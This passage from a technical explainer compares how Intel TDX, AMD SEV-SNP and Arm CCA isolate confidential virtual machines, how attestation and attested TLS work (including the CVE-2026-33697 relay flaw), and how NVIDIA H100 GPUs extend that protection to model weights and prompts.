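UEFI does much of the setup. The Secure Processor starts first, configures the routes from the processor to main memory and wakes one of the main cores, which runs UEFI. UEFI then starts the other cores and configures the routes to devices. On Linux servers, it also turns on the processor's memory encryption features, reserves space for the RMP and gives the processor its location.

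AMD relies on the Secure Processor to catch a dishonest setup. Before the first protected guest can start, the Secure Processor checks that SEV-SNP is on and correctly configured across all cores, and it writes the initial contents of the RMP. After that, other software can change the table only through special instructions or requests to the Secure Processor. These checks have not always been enough. Schlüter and colleagues used the device routes to divert the Secure Processor's own writes while it was setting up the RMP.

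## How Arm CCA isolates a virtual machine, and how the three designs differ

Arm put little of CCA into hardware. The processor separates the memory of protected guests, which Arm calls Realms, from everything else. Firmware does the rest, including some work that AMD assigns to the processor. CCA therefore resembles TDX more than SEV-SNP, although Arm splits the trusted firmware into two programs. *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, by Li, Li and colleagues, including three Arm employees, describes the design and the reasons for it.

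### Four worlds

Earlier Arm processors had two "worlds". The hypervisor, operating systems and applications run in the Normal world, also called Non-secure. The Secure world hosts the platform's own security services. The Realm Management Extension (RME), an optional part of the architecture as of Armv9.3-A, adds a Realm world for protected guests and a Root world for the firmware that switches the processor between the other three worlds.

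Worlds are separate from privilege levels. The Normal, Secure and Realm worlds each have a level for applications, one for operating system kernels and one for hypervisors. On most processors, more privileged software can access everything that less privileged software can. With RME, the provider's hypervisor still has a higher privilege level than the Realm's kernel, but it runs in a different world and can't access the Realm's registers or memory.

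| Software running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Secure world | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Realm world | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Root world | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### The granule protection table

Each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, which Arm calls a granule, belongs to one world at a time. The granule protection table records which world. On every memory access, the processor compares the world of the running software with the page's entry and raises a fault if the rules above forbid the access. Devices that read and write memory directly go through the same check.

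Under Arm CCA, a hypervisor that tries to read page 912, which holds the hospital's prompt, gets a fault instead of the zeros or ciphertext that the other two designs return.

Arm's table leaves out the owner and guest address that AMD's Reverse Map Table holds for each page. Li and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting such a table. The extra information for every page would complicate the cache of recent address translations and slow it down. Maintaining the table would also require either software more privileged than the hypervisor or complex new instructions, and those instructions would need microcode, which Arm's architecture doesn't use.

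As a result, the hardware can distinguish a Realm's pages from the hypervisor's but not from another Realm's, so firmware has to isolate Realms from each other.

### The Monitor and the RMM

The Monitor runs in the Root world at the highest privilege level. It switches the processor between worlds and is the only software that can change the granule protection table. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) runs in the Realm world at the hypervisor's level. It controls the Realms' page tables, saves and restores their registers, and separates Realms from one another with the same virtualization features that an ordinary hypervisor uses. The provider's hypervisor still schedules processors, allocates memory, drives the hardware and emulates devices. Li and colleagues say that the RMM can therefore be orders of magnitude smaller than a full hypervisor.

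The RMM and the Monitor both limit how much memory they can reach. The RMM maps a Realm's page only while working on it, whereas the Linux kernel keeps all physical memory mapped. The Monitor maps only its own code, a small stack and the granule protection table, and it never follows an address supplied by other software. These limits reduce what an attacker could do with a bug in either program. A flaw in the Monitor would still be the most serious, because the Monitor runs in the Root world, which can access every page on the server.

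Arm's approach depends heavily on this firmware being correct, and Li and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof for an early prototype.

### Delegating one page

The RMM has no pool of memory for Realms. The hypervisor has to hand over, or delegate, every page that a Realm uses. For page 912, the steps are these:

1. The hypervisor issues the delegate command. This instruction passes control to the Monitor, which switches the processor to the Realm world and starts the RMM.
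2. The RMM looks up page 912 in its own list, the granule status table, to confirm that the hypervisor hasn't already delegated it.
3. The RMM asks the Monitor to move the page to the Realm world.
4. The Monitor checks that the page belongs to the Normal world and changes its entry in the granule protection table.
5. The RMM marks the page as delegated, and the Monitor switches the processor back to the hypervisor.

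From step 4 on, the hypervisor can't read or write the page. No Realm owns it yet, and the RMM keeps it filled with zeros until the hypervisor asks to use it, for example as guest memory or part of a page table. The RMM tracks these uses in the granule status table, which the hardware never reads. Arm could therefore keep a very simple granule protection table, which the hardware checks constantly.

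### Creating and running a Realm

To create a Realm, the hypervisor sends the RMM a series of commands.

1. It delegates a page and asks the RMM to create the Realm. The RMM uses the page for the Realm's descriptor, which holds its settings.
2. It supplies more delegated pages for the Realm's page tables. These have the same format as an ordinary guest's second-level tables.
3. It loads the boot image. For each page, the hypervisor gives the RMM a delegated page, a guest address and a Normal-world page to copy from. The RMM copies the data and hashes it with the address into the Realm's measurement.
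4. It creates an execution context for each virtual processor, where the RMM stores that processor's registers.
5. It activates the Realm. The measurement is now final. The hypervisor can add memory only at unused guest addresses, and it can't choose the contents.

To run a virtual processor, the hypervisor calls the RMM and passes it a small record. According to slides by Arm (2023), the record can include virtual interrupts and the answer to a read from an emulated device. When the Realm stops, the RMM returns another record with the reason and the details the hypervisor needs to respond, such as the state of the timers. The host cannot see the saved context.

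Each Realm has a protected range of guest addresses, which the RMM maps only to Realm-world pages. Outside that range, the hypervisor can ask the RMM to map ordinary memory, or it can emulate a device. The Realm's kernel can therefore determine from an address whether memory is private. Network and disk traffic passes through shared buffers, so the guest has to encrypt it, as on TDX and SEV-SNP.

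The hypervisor can take page 912 back at any time. The RMM overwrites the page with zeros before the Monitor returns it to the Normal world. If the Realm later uses the guest address that the page backed, the access faults to the RMM, which stops the Realm from running any further. The hypervisor can't place another page at that address without the Realm's permission. The host could therefore crash the service that holds the list of clinicians, but it couldn't bring back the old "allowed" entry.

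This rule may also make it harder to spy on a Realm through page faults, as a hypervisor can on SEV-SNP. A host that reclaimed a Realm's private page to learn when the guest needed it would find out only once, because the Realm would then stop.

### Encryption, and what Arm leaves to the chip maker

The granule protection table keeps out software, but it can't stop someone from reading the memory chips directly. Arm's architecture therefore also requires Realm memory to be encrypted. In the basic version, all Realms on a server share one encryption context, meaning the key or tweak that the memory controller uses. So if a mistake in the RMM mapped the hospital's page into another customer's Realm, that customer would read the prompt in plaintext.

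An optional extension, Memory Encryption Contexts, gives each Realm its own encryption context. The RMM assigns the Realm a number, called a MECID, and loads it into a processor register before the Realm runs. The Realm's accesses to private memory carry the MECID to the memory controller, which uses it to select the key or tweak. In the accident described above, the other customer would read scrambled data. The extension doesn't protect against an attacker who fully controls the RMM, because the attacker could load the hospital's MECID. TDX and SEV-SNP always give each guest its own key.

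Li and colleagues leave physical attacks on memory out of their threat model because defending against them takes additional hardware. These include live probing, the replay of old contents and cold boot attacks, in which a thief recovers data from memory chips soon after the power goes off. Each chip maker therefore decides how far to go beyond basic encryption, for example by adding authentication codes that detect altered data. Two servers that both support CCA might differ greatly in how well they protect a developer's weights against someone with access to the machine room. Li and colleagues also leave out known side channels, which software has to block with the mitigations the architecture provides.

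Microsoft designed its own memory controller for Cobalt 200, the Arm server processor it builds for its Azure cloud. Bilgin and Stemen (2025), in *Announcing Cobalt 200*, say that the controller encrypts memory by default and that the chip implements CCA. They don't mention separate encryption contexts for each Realm or any check for altered memory.

Cobalt 200 also raises a problem of trust. With TDX and SEV-SNP, Intel or AMD supplies the chip and the cloud provider owns the server, so an insider at one company doesn't control both. Microsoft would fill both roles for a Realm on Cobalt 200, so a hospital that wants protection from Microsoft would be relying on a chip that Microsoft designed.

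### Software and hardware at the end of 2026

CCA needs support in the guest's operating system, the host's hypervisor and the RMM. Guest support is the furthest along. Price (2025) reports in *arm64: Support for Arm CCA in KVM* that the Linux developers merged it for version 6.14.

The host side has taken much longer. Price (2023) posted the first 28 patches for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, in January 2023. Version 15 followed in July 2026 and version 16, with 45 patches, in August. The slow pace in 2026 may be partly because Arm's kernel developers had other work. LinuxBot's repost of Phoronix's *"So Many AI-Fueled Fixes" Means No New ARM64 KVM Features* attributes the lack of new ARM64 KVM features in Linux 7.2 to the large number of fixes that came out of AI tools.

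Linux 7.4, which Larabel (2026) expects around 20 December in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements*, might change this. Phoronix's *AMD EPYC Zen 6 PML Support, ARM64 On s390 Merged* lists "more work on ARM confidential compute" among the release's KVM changes, but does not state whether an unmodified kernel can now host Realms.

The RMM's interface is still changing too. Version 15 of the patches targets the second beta of RMM 2.0. In earlier versions, the hypervisor had to supply spare pages in advance for some operations, such as creating a virtual processor. Under 2.0, the RMM can pause an operation to request or return memory, then continue. The pause also lets the host handle interrupts. Price (2026) left out one of the beta's changes because the specification's editors will probably reverse it. By July, the open-source RMM had most of the 2.0 features that the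 patches need.

QEMU, the program that usually sets up virtual machines for KVM, has less mature support for Realms. *Add Realm support to QEMU-VMM* (Poirier, 2026), a set of 25 patches posted in July as a request for comments, provides the minimum needed to start a Realm. Poirier tested the patches on an emulated Arm server. They don't let a Realm use a physical device directly, which matters for a model that runs on a GPU. The Linux patches that let a Realm verify and accept such a device were also still a request for comments in April, when K.V posted the fourth version of *coco/TSM*.

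Chip makers have begun supporting CCA before the main Linux kernel fully does. NVIDIA's Vera, a server processor that the company pairs with its Rubin GPUs, also supports CCA. NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum* lists more than 40 CCA patches that are in the company's own version of Linux 6.18 but not in the main kernel. One adds support for MECIDs, which suggests that Vera can give each Realm its own encryption context. Another adds a kernel setting that controls whether KVM offers Realms.

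Nobody appears to be selling Realm virtual machines yet. The most likely place to find them is Microsoft's Cobalt 200, a chip that customers can rent. Microsoft opened a preview in June 2026, and Spcnet.it's *Azure Cobalt 200* (2026) reports general availability from the company's Ignite conference in November. The preview and the reported release have the same five families of virtual machines, none of them confidential. The evidence for other clouds is only indirect. The public software isn't ready for a commercial service, but a provider could write its own host software or carry private patches, as NVIDIA does.

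### The three designs side by side

The designs differ most in what they trust to manage the guest's memory. Like Intel, Arm takes the page table away from the hypervisor, so the RMM has to be as free of serious bugs as the TDX module. The RMM controls the entire table, including the entries for shared memory, while a TDX hypervisor edits the shared part itself. The hypervisor still has to know which private pages it has mapped. According to Phoronix's *Intel TDX Support For KVM Finally Expected To Debut In Mainline Linux*, KVM tracks them on TDX by keeping a mirror copy of the private table. On CCA, the hypervisor can ask the RMM for a table entry.

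Separation between customers is weakest on a CCA chip without per-Realm encryption, where it depends on the RMM alone. That matters less to a developer who rents a whole GPU server, because no other customers share the machine.

TDX and SEV-SNP are also several years ahead of Arm CCA in practice. Phoronix's *AMD With Upstream Linux Nears "The Ultimate Goal Of Confidential Computing"* describes SEV-SNP host code entering Linux 6.9 in 2024, and Linux 6.16 added support for hosting TDX guests in 2025. Developers are now making the AMD code faster. Root.cz's *Linuxové jádro dostává velké optimalizace pro AMD* reports that Linux 7.4 should support a feature, new in AMD's Zen 6 server chips, that skips Reverse Map Table checks in regions without protected memory.

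| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the page table for private memory | TDX module | Hypervisor | RMM |
| How the design enforces ownership | The module tracks each page's owner; the processor reserves the guests' keys for TDX | The processor checks the owner and guest address in the Reverse Map Table | The processor checks the page's world; the RMM tracks which Realm uses it |
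| What host software gets when it reads a private page | Zeros | Ciphertext, which recent chips can hide | A fault |
| Encryption keys | One per guest | One per guest | One context for all Realms, or one per Realm with an optional extension |
| Detection of data altered in the memory chips | Only in cryptographic integrity mode | None | Depends on the chip |
| Detection of old data restored in the memory chips | None | None | Depends on the chip |
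| Trusted firmware | TDX module, its loaders and Intel's attestation enclaves | Secure Processor firmware and processor microcode | Monitor and RMM |
| Openness of that firmware | Intel publishes source code for the module and loaders | AMD publishes source code for part of the firmware | Open-source versions exist; a chip maker may ship its own |
| Limit on the number of guests | Keys reserved for TDX; room for 47 guests in one Linux example | Keys; 1,006 on the EPYC 9004 series | Memory; per-Realm encryption may add a limit on contexts |
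| Hosting on standard Linux | Since 6.16 | Merged in stages from 6.9 | Patch series at version 16 in August 2026; some CCA work merged for 7.4 |
| Availability to cloud customers | On sale | On sale | Chips in use; no Realm virtual machines apparently on sale |

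## How a customer checks the machine before sending secrets

On all three architectures, the hypervisor can load its own software into a new guest. Before sending a secret, a customer therefore uses attestation to compare the guest's measurement with the expected value. Whoever makes this check is called the relying party. In the running example, the relying parties are the developer, who holds the key to the encrypted weights, and the hospital, which holds the patient records.

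### From boot to the first prompt

Suppose the developer stores the encrypted weights on the rented server's disk and keeps the decryption key on a key server in its own office.

1. *A fresh random value.* The guest boots and asks the key server for the key. The key server replies with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. *The measurement.* The platform already holds the hash of the boot image from when the hypervisor built the guest. As the guest loads its kernel and serving software, it can record their hashes too.
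3. *The signed report.* The guest generates a key pair and keeps the private half in its private memory. It hashes the public half together with the nonce and requests a report. The platform copies this hash into a 64-byte field, adds the measurements and signs everything. The provider can't answer with an old report, because an old one wouldn't contain the nonce.
4. *The certificate chain.* The key server checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to a root key that the chip's vendor publishes. It also checks the vendor's list of revoked certificates.
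5. *The firmware versions.* A genuine chip running flawed old firmware still produces a valid signature. The report therefore includes version numbers, which the key server compares with the minimum it accepts. Intel publishes signed lists that rate each combination of versions, for example as up to date or out of date.
6. *The expected hashes.* The key server compares the measurements with those of the image it approved and confirms that debug mode is off.
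7. *The key release.* The key server encrypts the weights key with the guest's public key and sends it. The provider's network carries the message, but only the guest can open it.
8. *The start of service.* The guest decrypts the weights in private memory, passes them to the GPU (which signs a report of its own) and begins to accept connections. The hospital's software then runs the same checks for itself before it sends a prompt.

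A relying party can also have a separate verifier check the report. *TLS and TEEs*, a post about the confidential AI system Cocos AI, describes two ways to do this. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the report to the verifier and gets a verdict back. In the passport model, the guest first gets a signed verdict, then shows it to each relying party. Cocos AI uses the background-check model, with the verifier built into the client's software and the expected values in a policy file. The passport model suits a service with many small clients, but a verdict can go out of date while the guest is using it.

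### What each architecture signs

On TDX, the hash of the boot image is called MRTD. Four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) cover what loads later. Guest software can't overwrite an RTMR and can only ask the TDX module to extend it:

R_new = SHA-384(R_old ‖ d)

Here d is the hash of the new component, and ‖ joins two values end to end. A malicious kernel module could add entries after its own, but it couldn't remove the entry that recorded it. The guest sends a log of the individual hashes to the relying party, which recomputes the chain and checks whether it ends at the value in the signed report.

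The processor authenticates a TDX report with a secret that never leaves the processor, so only the same machine can check the report. Intel's quoting enclave, a small SGX program on the server, checks the report and signs it with an attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote, and anyone can verify it. Another Intel enclave certifies the attestation key, using a key that Intel has certified for that machine. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* presents formal models of attestation on TDX and CCA. Once the TDX model included the initialization phase, integrity, freshness and secrecy no longer held for the trusted computing base that Intel claims. Customers who rely on a quote may therefore have to trust more components than Intel lists.

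On SEV-SNP, the Secure Processor itself signs the report. The launch measurement covers the boot image, and the hardware has no equivalent of TDX's RTMRs. Image builders therefore put hashes of the kernel and its settings into the measured boot image, or record later software in a virtual TPM.

The Secure Processor can sign with either of two keys. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) belongs to a single chip. The firmware derives it from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware's version, as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues explain in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (2026). The chip therefore signs with a different key after a firmware update. The Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) belongs to a cloud provider, which gets it from AMD and loads it onto its servers. The VLEK's certificate names the provider.

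CCA produces two signed tokens. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) signs the Realm token, which contains the hash of the boot image, four registers for later software and the relying party's nonce. A security subsystem on the chip uses a separate key to sign the platform token, which describes the chip and its firmware, including the RMM. The platform token also contains a hash of the RMM's public signing key, which links the two tokens. Without that link, an attacker could combine a Realm token from a machine with broken firmware and a platform token from a sound machine.

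Arm doesn't make the servers, so the chip maker or another party has to vouch for the platform key. On Cobalt 200, that would probably be Microsoft.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the boot image | MRTD | Launch measurement | Realm Initial Measurement |
| Record of later software | Four runtime registers | None in hardware; a virtual TPM can keep one | Four extensible registers |
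| Signer | Quoting enclave | Secure Processor | RMM for the Realm token; security subsystem for the platform token |
| Signing key | Quoting enclave's attestation key | VCEK or VLEK | Realm attestation key; platform attestation key |
| Who vouches for the key | Intel | AMD | Chip maker or another endorser |

Anyone who steals one of these signing keys can forge reports, and researchers with physical access to servers have extracted some of them.

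### What a matching hash tells the hospital

The developer built the image, so it knows what software the expected hash identifies. The hospital sees only a 48-byte hash, and a match doesn't show whether the software keeps copies of the prompts.

To learn more, the hospital or an auditor has to connect the hash to source code. Compiling the same code twice often gives different output, because compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps, order files differently or change between versions. A reproducible build holds these constant, so anyone can compile the published source and get the same measurement. The auditor can't rebuild the image if the cloud provider supplies the guest's boot firmware without its source.

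A public log helps when some of the code is secret. The operator commits the hash of every release to an append-only record, and clients refuse to connect to a server whose measurement isn't in it. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes such a check for its service for running AI features on WhatsApp messages, in which the user's device compares the measurements with a third party's record while setting up the session. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a commentary on a related Meta product, reports that Cloudflare hosts that product's log. Meta could still release a version that leaks messages, but it couldn't give that version to a few targeted users without leaving a public trace. The log is only useful if someone examines the releases.

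Measurements also don't cover what happens after the guest records them. *SoK* (2025), a study of trust relationships in cloud confidential VMs, describes attestation as a way to verify a workload's initial state. An intruder who later exploits a bug in the serving software doesn't change the hash of the image. Software that arrives after boot needs its own controls, which can also have flaws. Contrast, made by Edgeless Systems, runs containers (packaged applications) in confidential VMs under policies it generates. In August 2026 the company disclosed that these policies didn't detect every substituted container image, a flaw with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

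### When the provider does the checking

Cloud providers offer their own attestation services, which verify the report and return a signed token. The provider's key-management service can then release the weights key automatically if the token meets the developer's policy. This way, the developer does not have to handle each chip vendor's report format and certificates.

The provider then becomes a trusted party again. If it were dishonest, it could sign a token for a guest that fails the checks, or for no guest at all. A provider that also stores the weights key could use it directly. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of their draft, quotes a spokesperson for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) as saying that confidential computing doesn't remove dependence on other services such as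 identity and key management.

Verification services run by the chip makers require less additional trust. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* used Intel's Trust Authority and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service in a test of confidential VMs on Google Cloud. The customer already has to trust both companies' hardware, but also depends on them to run an online service securely. A developer that wants to protect its model weights from the cloud provider should run the verifier and the key server itself, or have a company unconnected to the provider run them.

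### Tying the report to the connection

A valid report shows that an approved guest exists somewhere. The hospital also has to know that this guest is at the other end of its encrypted connection. The connection normally uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. Combining TLS with attestation is called attested TLS.

*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which proposed an early design for Intel SGX, describes the risk of relay attacks, in which a compromised server presents a report that describes another machine. The design counters this by placing the attestation data in the server's TLS certificate, which ties the data to the server's key and requires no changes to existing TLS libraries.

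Replay attacks reuse an old report and are easier to stop. The security firm Trail of Bits found such a weakness when it audited Meta's WhatsApp service. According to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who compromised one session could have reused that session's report indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta responded by including in every report the random number that the client sends at the start of a TLS connection. Old reports then fail, but an attacker can still fetch a new one.

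### Seven bindings and the relay attack

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested whether the usual ways of binding a report to a TLS connection withstand such an attacker. They modelled TLS 1.3 in ProVerif, a tool that automatically searches protocols for attacks, and studied designs that send the report during the handshake, the opening exchange of a connection.

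In the handshake, the client and server first agree on a shared secret using the Diffie-Hellman method. They derive a key from that secret and the messages so far, and use it to encrypt the rest of the handshake. The server then proves its identity and sends a closing message called Finished. Both sides derive the application key, which encrypts the hospital's prompts, from everything up to that message.

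The researchers asked whether a report determines these secrets. That would mean that if a client accepts report *ev* on a connection with secret *x*, and a genuine server issued *ev* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* must equal *y*. They tested this for the Diffie-Hellman secret, the handshake key and the application key. A binding that holds for one of these also holds for those listed before it. If the binding fails for the application key, the hospital could be sending its prompts to someone other than the guest in the report.

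| Value that the guest puts in the report | Strongest level reached |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | None |
| A separate attestation nonce | None |
| Server's public key | None |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | None |
| Early exporter (a value derived from the client's first message) | Diffie-Hellman secret |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Diffie-Hellman secret |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Diffie-Hellman secret |
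| The researchers' own proposal | Handshake key |

None of the seven existing methods stopped a relay. With a nonce alone, an attacker can intercept the hospital's connection, open a second connection to a genuine guest and pass on the hospital's nonce. The guest returns a valid, fresh report, which the attacker forwards. The hospital accepts it and sends its prompts to the attacker's machine. The 2026 slides list Meta's design under the nonce-only method, so the nonce that Meta added against replay didn't stop a relay.

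Including the server's public key in the signed report makes the attack harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key, which the guest creates for TLS and keeps in its memory. The private key might leak through a bug, the guest's operators might supply it from outside, or it might be predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while signalling success. The signed report shows that the guest supplied a certain public key, but not that only the guest holds the private key.

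The researchers and some other designers disagree about this condition. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for showing who owns an attested machine, calls schemes robust if they include session data such as the server's certificate, and weak if they include only a nonce. That is reasonable if the guest never loses its key. But an attacker could extract a key from any genuine guest running the approved image, perhaps one on a server the attacker owns, and use it to intercept the prompts the hospital sends to a different machine.

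The proposed fix does not cover the application key because a report sent during the handshake must go out before the Finished message, and the key depends on that message. Sardar and colleagues conclude that no design that sends the report during the handshake can reach the third level without changing TLS.

### The affected services and their replies

The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-33697 and has a severity score of 7.5. It affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX, according to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697* explains that the report is tied to the short-lived TLS key but not to the connection, so an attacker who has that key can carry out a relay attack. The researchers told the developer in October 2025 and informed the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes TLS, in January 2026.

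| Service or project | Reply by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published the flaw in March; from version 0.9.0, sends the report after the handshake |
| Reference code of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Declared vulnerable on 17 July and archived five days later |
| An IETF draft for attested TLS | Withdrawn by its authors on 23 July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published the flaw on 29 July; offers an optional check of hardware identifiers, available since version 1.16.0 |
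| Privasys | Published several related flaws; archived its old code in September and moved to reports after the handshake |
| Meta's Private Processing | Updated its specification to combine a nonce with the server's public key |

Sardar and colleagues still list Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable. Their September timeline contains no reply from Meta to these findings.

Severity scores are a poor basis for comparing flaws in attested TLS with hardware attacks. The researchers call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing partly because its flaws score higher than the published hardware attacks. But several physical attacks have no CVE entry because the chip makers consider them out of scope, and the standard formula gives lower scores to hardware attacks that need administrator access. The draft's count of 20 published CVEs also covers errors in surrounding code,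 such as how programs store keys or parse input. In one of them, Cocos AI could accept an SEV-SNP report whose 64-byte field was empty or missing, which left out the binding altogether.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the findings but objects to headlines saying that confidential computing's core trust mechanism has failed. Anjuna argues that the researchers broke one protocol construction, not the hardware or attestation itself. The available fix supports that view. The client and server can complete an ordinary handshake, then the client sends a nonce and the guest returns a report that includes a value derived from the connection's secrets. This exchange adds one round trip, and the client can repeat it later without reconnecting. Sardar and colleagues believe that this reaches the third level, but their published results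 cover only reports sent during the handshake.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which is meant to work without changes to existing services. It ties the report to the guest's state for the current connection, while the service keeps its ordinary certificate. The paper compares TLSLatch's speed on Hygon confidential VMs, a Chinese design, with that of plain TLS and four other attested configurations.

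### What runs, but not where

Even a report that matches its connection doesn't show where the machine is, because any server with a suitable chip can run the approved image and produce a valid report. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, point out that Intel's attested TLS and a proposed IETF version send the report in place of the server's usual certificate. The client then checks the software but no longer checks which server answered, so an attacker could divert the hospital's connection to another server running the same software.

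*TEE Anchor* argues that diversion matters only if it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically tamper with. An attacker can get such a machine by buying a server. The developer's weights are exposed in the same way, particularly if the developer has published the image so that others can check it. An attacker with a copy of the encrypted weights could run the genuine image on their own server, pass every check in the list above, receive the decryption key, and then try to read the weights from memory with a probe.

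The key server can prevent this by accepting only known machines. Intel and AMD reports can carry identifiers for the hardware, although an AMD host can blank out the chip's identifier. Contrast's optional fix compares such identifiers with a list, but Edgeless Systems supplies the list, so its customers have to trust the company. On SEV-SNP, the developer can instead insist on a VLEK signature and check the provider's name in the certificate. *TEE Anchor* proposes a more general scheme, in which an organization endorses its own machines across different TEE designs.

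These checks keep out a stranger's server, but not the provider's own staff, who can physically reach the machines on the list.

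## Extending protection from the processor to the GPU

Once the key server has released the key, the guest can decrypt the weights in its private memory. To run a large model at a useful speed, it then has to copy them to a GPU. The GPU is a separate device, usually attached by a PCI Express (PCIe) bus that the host controls.

A disk or a network card can handle data that the guest has already encrypted, but a GPU needs the weights and the prompt in plaintext to compute on them. On an ordinary GPU, the host's administrators can read that plaintext through the address windows that PCIe provides for managing devices. Watching the traffic may also be enough to reconstruct a model. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that reconstructed neural networks by snooping on memory and PCIe buses.

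The processor's own defences also stop a GPU from fetching the weights from private memory. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP*, an AMD server checks who owns a page whenever a device tries to access it. NVIDIA's GPUs have so far worked around this by exchanging encrypted copies with the guest through shared memory. A newer method gives an approved GPU direct access to the guest's private memory.

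### Setting up an H100

NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, introduced the first commercial GPUs with a confidential mode. The mode works only alongside a confidential VM, and AI programs run in it without changes. NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together how it works from driver code, patents and intercepted messages. The GPU goes through these steps before it receives any weights:

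1. *Reset.* The operator turns on confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU next resets. Small control processors on the GPU then start in sequence, and each runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. *Firewall.* The GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and from the Compute Protected Region, the large part of GPU memory that will hold the plaintext.
3. *Key agreement.* NVIDIA's driver in the guest and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices. From the secret they derive 44 keys, with separate ones for different engines and directions of traffic.
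4. *Signed report.* A verifier program in the guest sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns the nonce and 64 measurement records, signed with a key that it derived at boot from a secret fused into the chip and from its firmware.
5. *Certificate check.* The verifier follows the certificates from that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
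6. *Comparison.* The verifier downloads reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the report. If they match, the guest can mark the GPU as ready and start its programs.

Confidential mode also restricts other ways of accessing the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that the mode disables the debug port and performance counters and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic health readings. A separate development mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. A relying party should reject a GPU in that mode, just as it would reject a TDX guest in debug mode.

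Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space from the host, 4 bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them reveals something useful.

### Copying the weights through shared memory

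The guest and the GPU exchange data through bounce buffers, areas of shared memory that the host can also read. To send part of the model's weights, the driver encrypts it in private memory, attaches an authentication tag and puts the result in a bounce buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks the tag and decrypts the data into the protected region of GPU memory. The model's answer to a prompt returns by the same steps in reverse. Once a compute engine on the GPU has accessed the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing any other memory, so a faulty or malicious program can't write the plaintext somewhere the host could read it.

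The encryption is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Unlike the memory encryption on TDX and SEV-SNP, it mixes a new counter value into every message, so the same prompt sent twice produces two unrelated ciphertexts. The receiver keeps its own count and rejects replayed messages. An attacker probing the PCIe bus therefore faces stronger encryption than one probing the server's memory modules, which also hold the weights while the guest prepares them.

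Gu and colleagues examined six paths that data takes between the guest and an H100. On two of them, they found leaks that might also let the host interfere:

- *Commands to the GPU's control processor.* The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the queue's headers in plaintext. A hostile host can follow the commands' progress and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them by changing the queue's pointers.
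- *Erasing GPU memory.* The driver signs its erase commands without encrypting them. The signal that reports completion has no protection at all, because the engine that sends it can decrypt but not encrypt. An attacker could tamper with the signal.

The researchers also found smaller leaks on other paths, such as timing that depends on how much data the driver moves. None of the leaks exposed weights or prompts, but those travel mainly through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for running programs on the GPU, which the researchers couldn't inspect. They saw CUDA request keys and call encryption functions, but rated the security of this path as unknown.

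A later measurement gives indirect evidence that CUDA does encrypt the data. The June 2026 study *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* moved 8.25 gibibytes from a B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU, into a guest, and the guest's encryption library decrypted 8.44 gibibytes during the transfer. This suggests that practically all of the data crossed the bus encrypted, though the study measured speed and didn't audit security.

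Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They tested a single GPU with driver versions 550 and 570, and later drivers may behave differently.

### Plaintext in GPU memory

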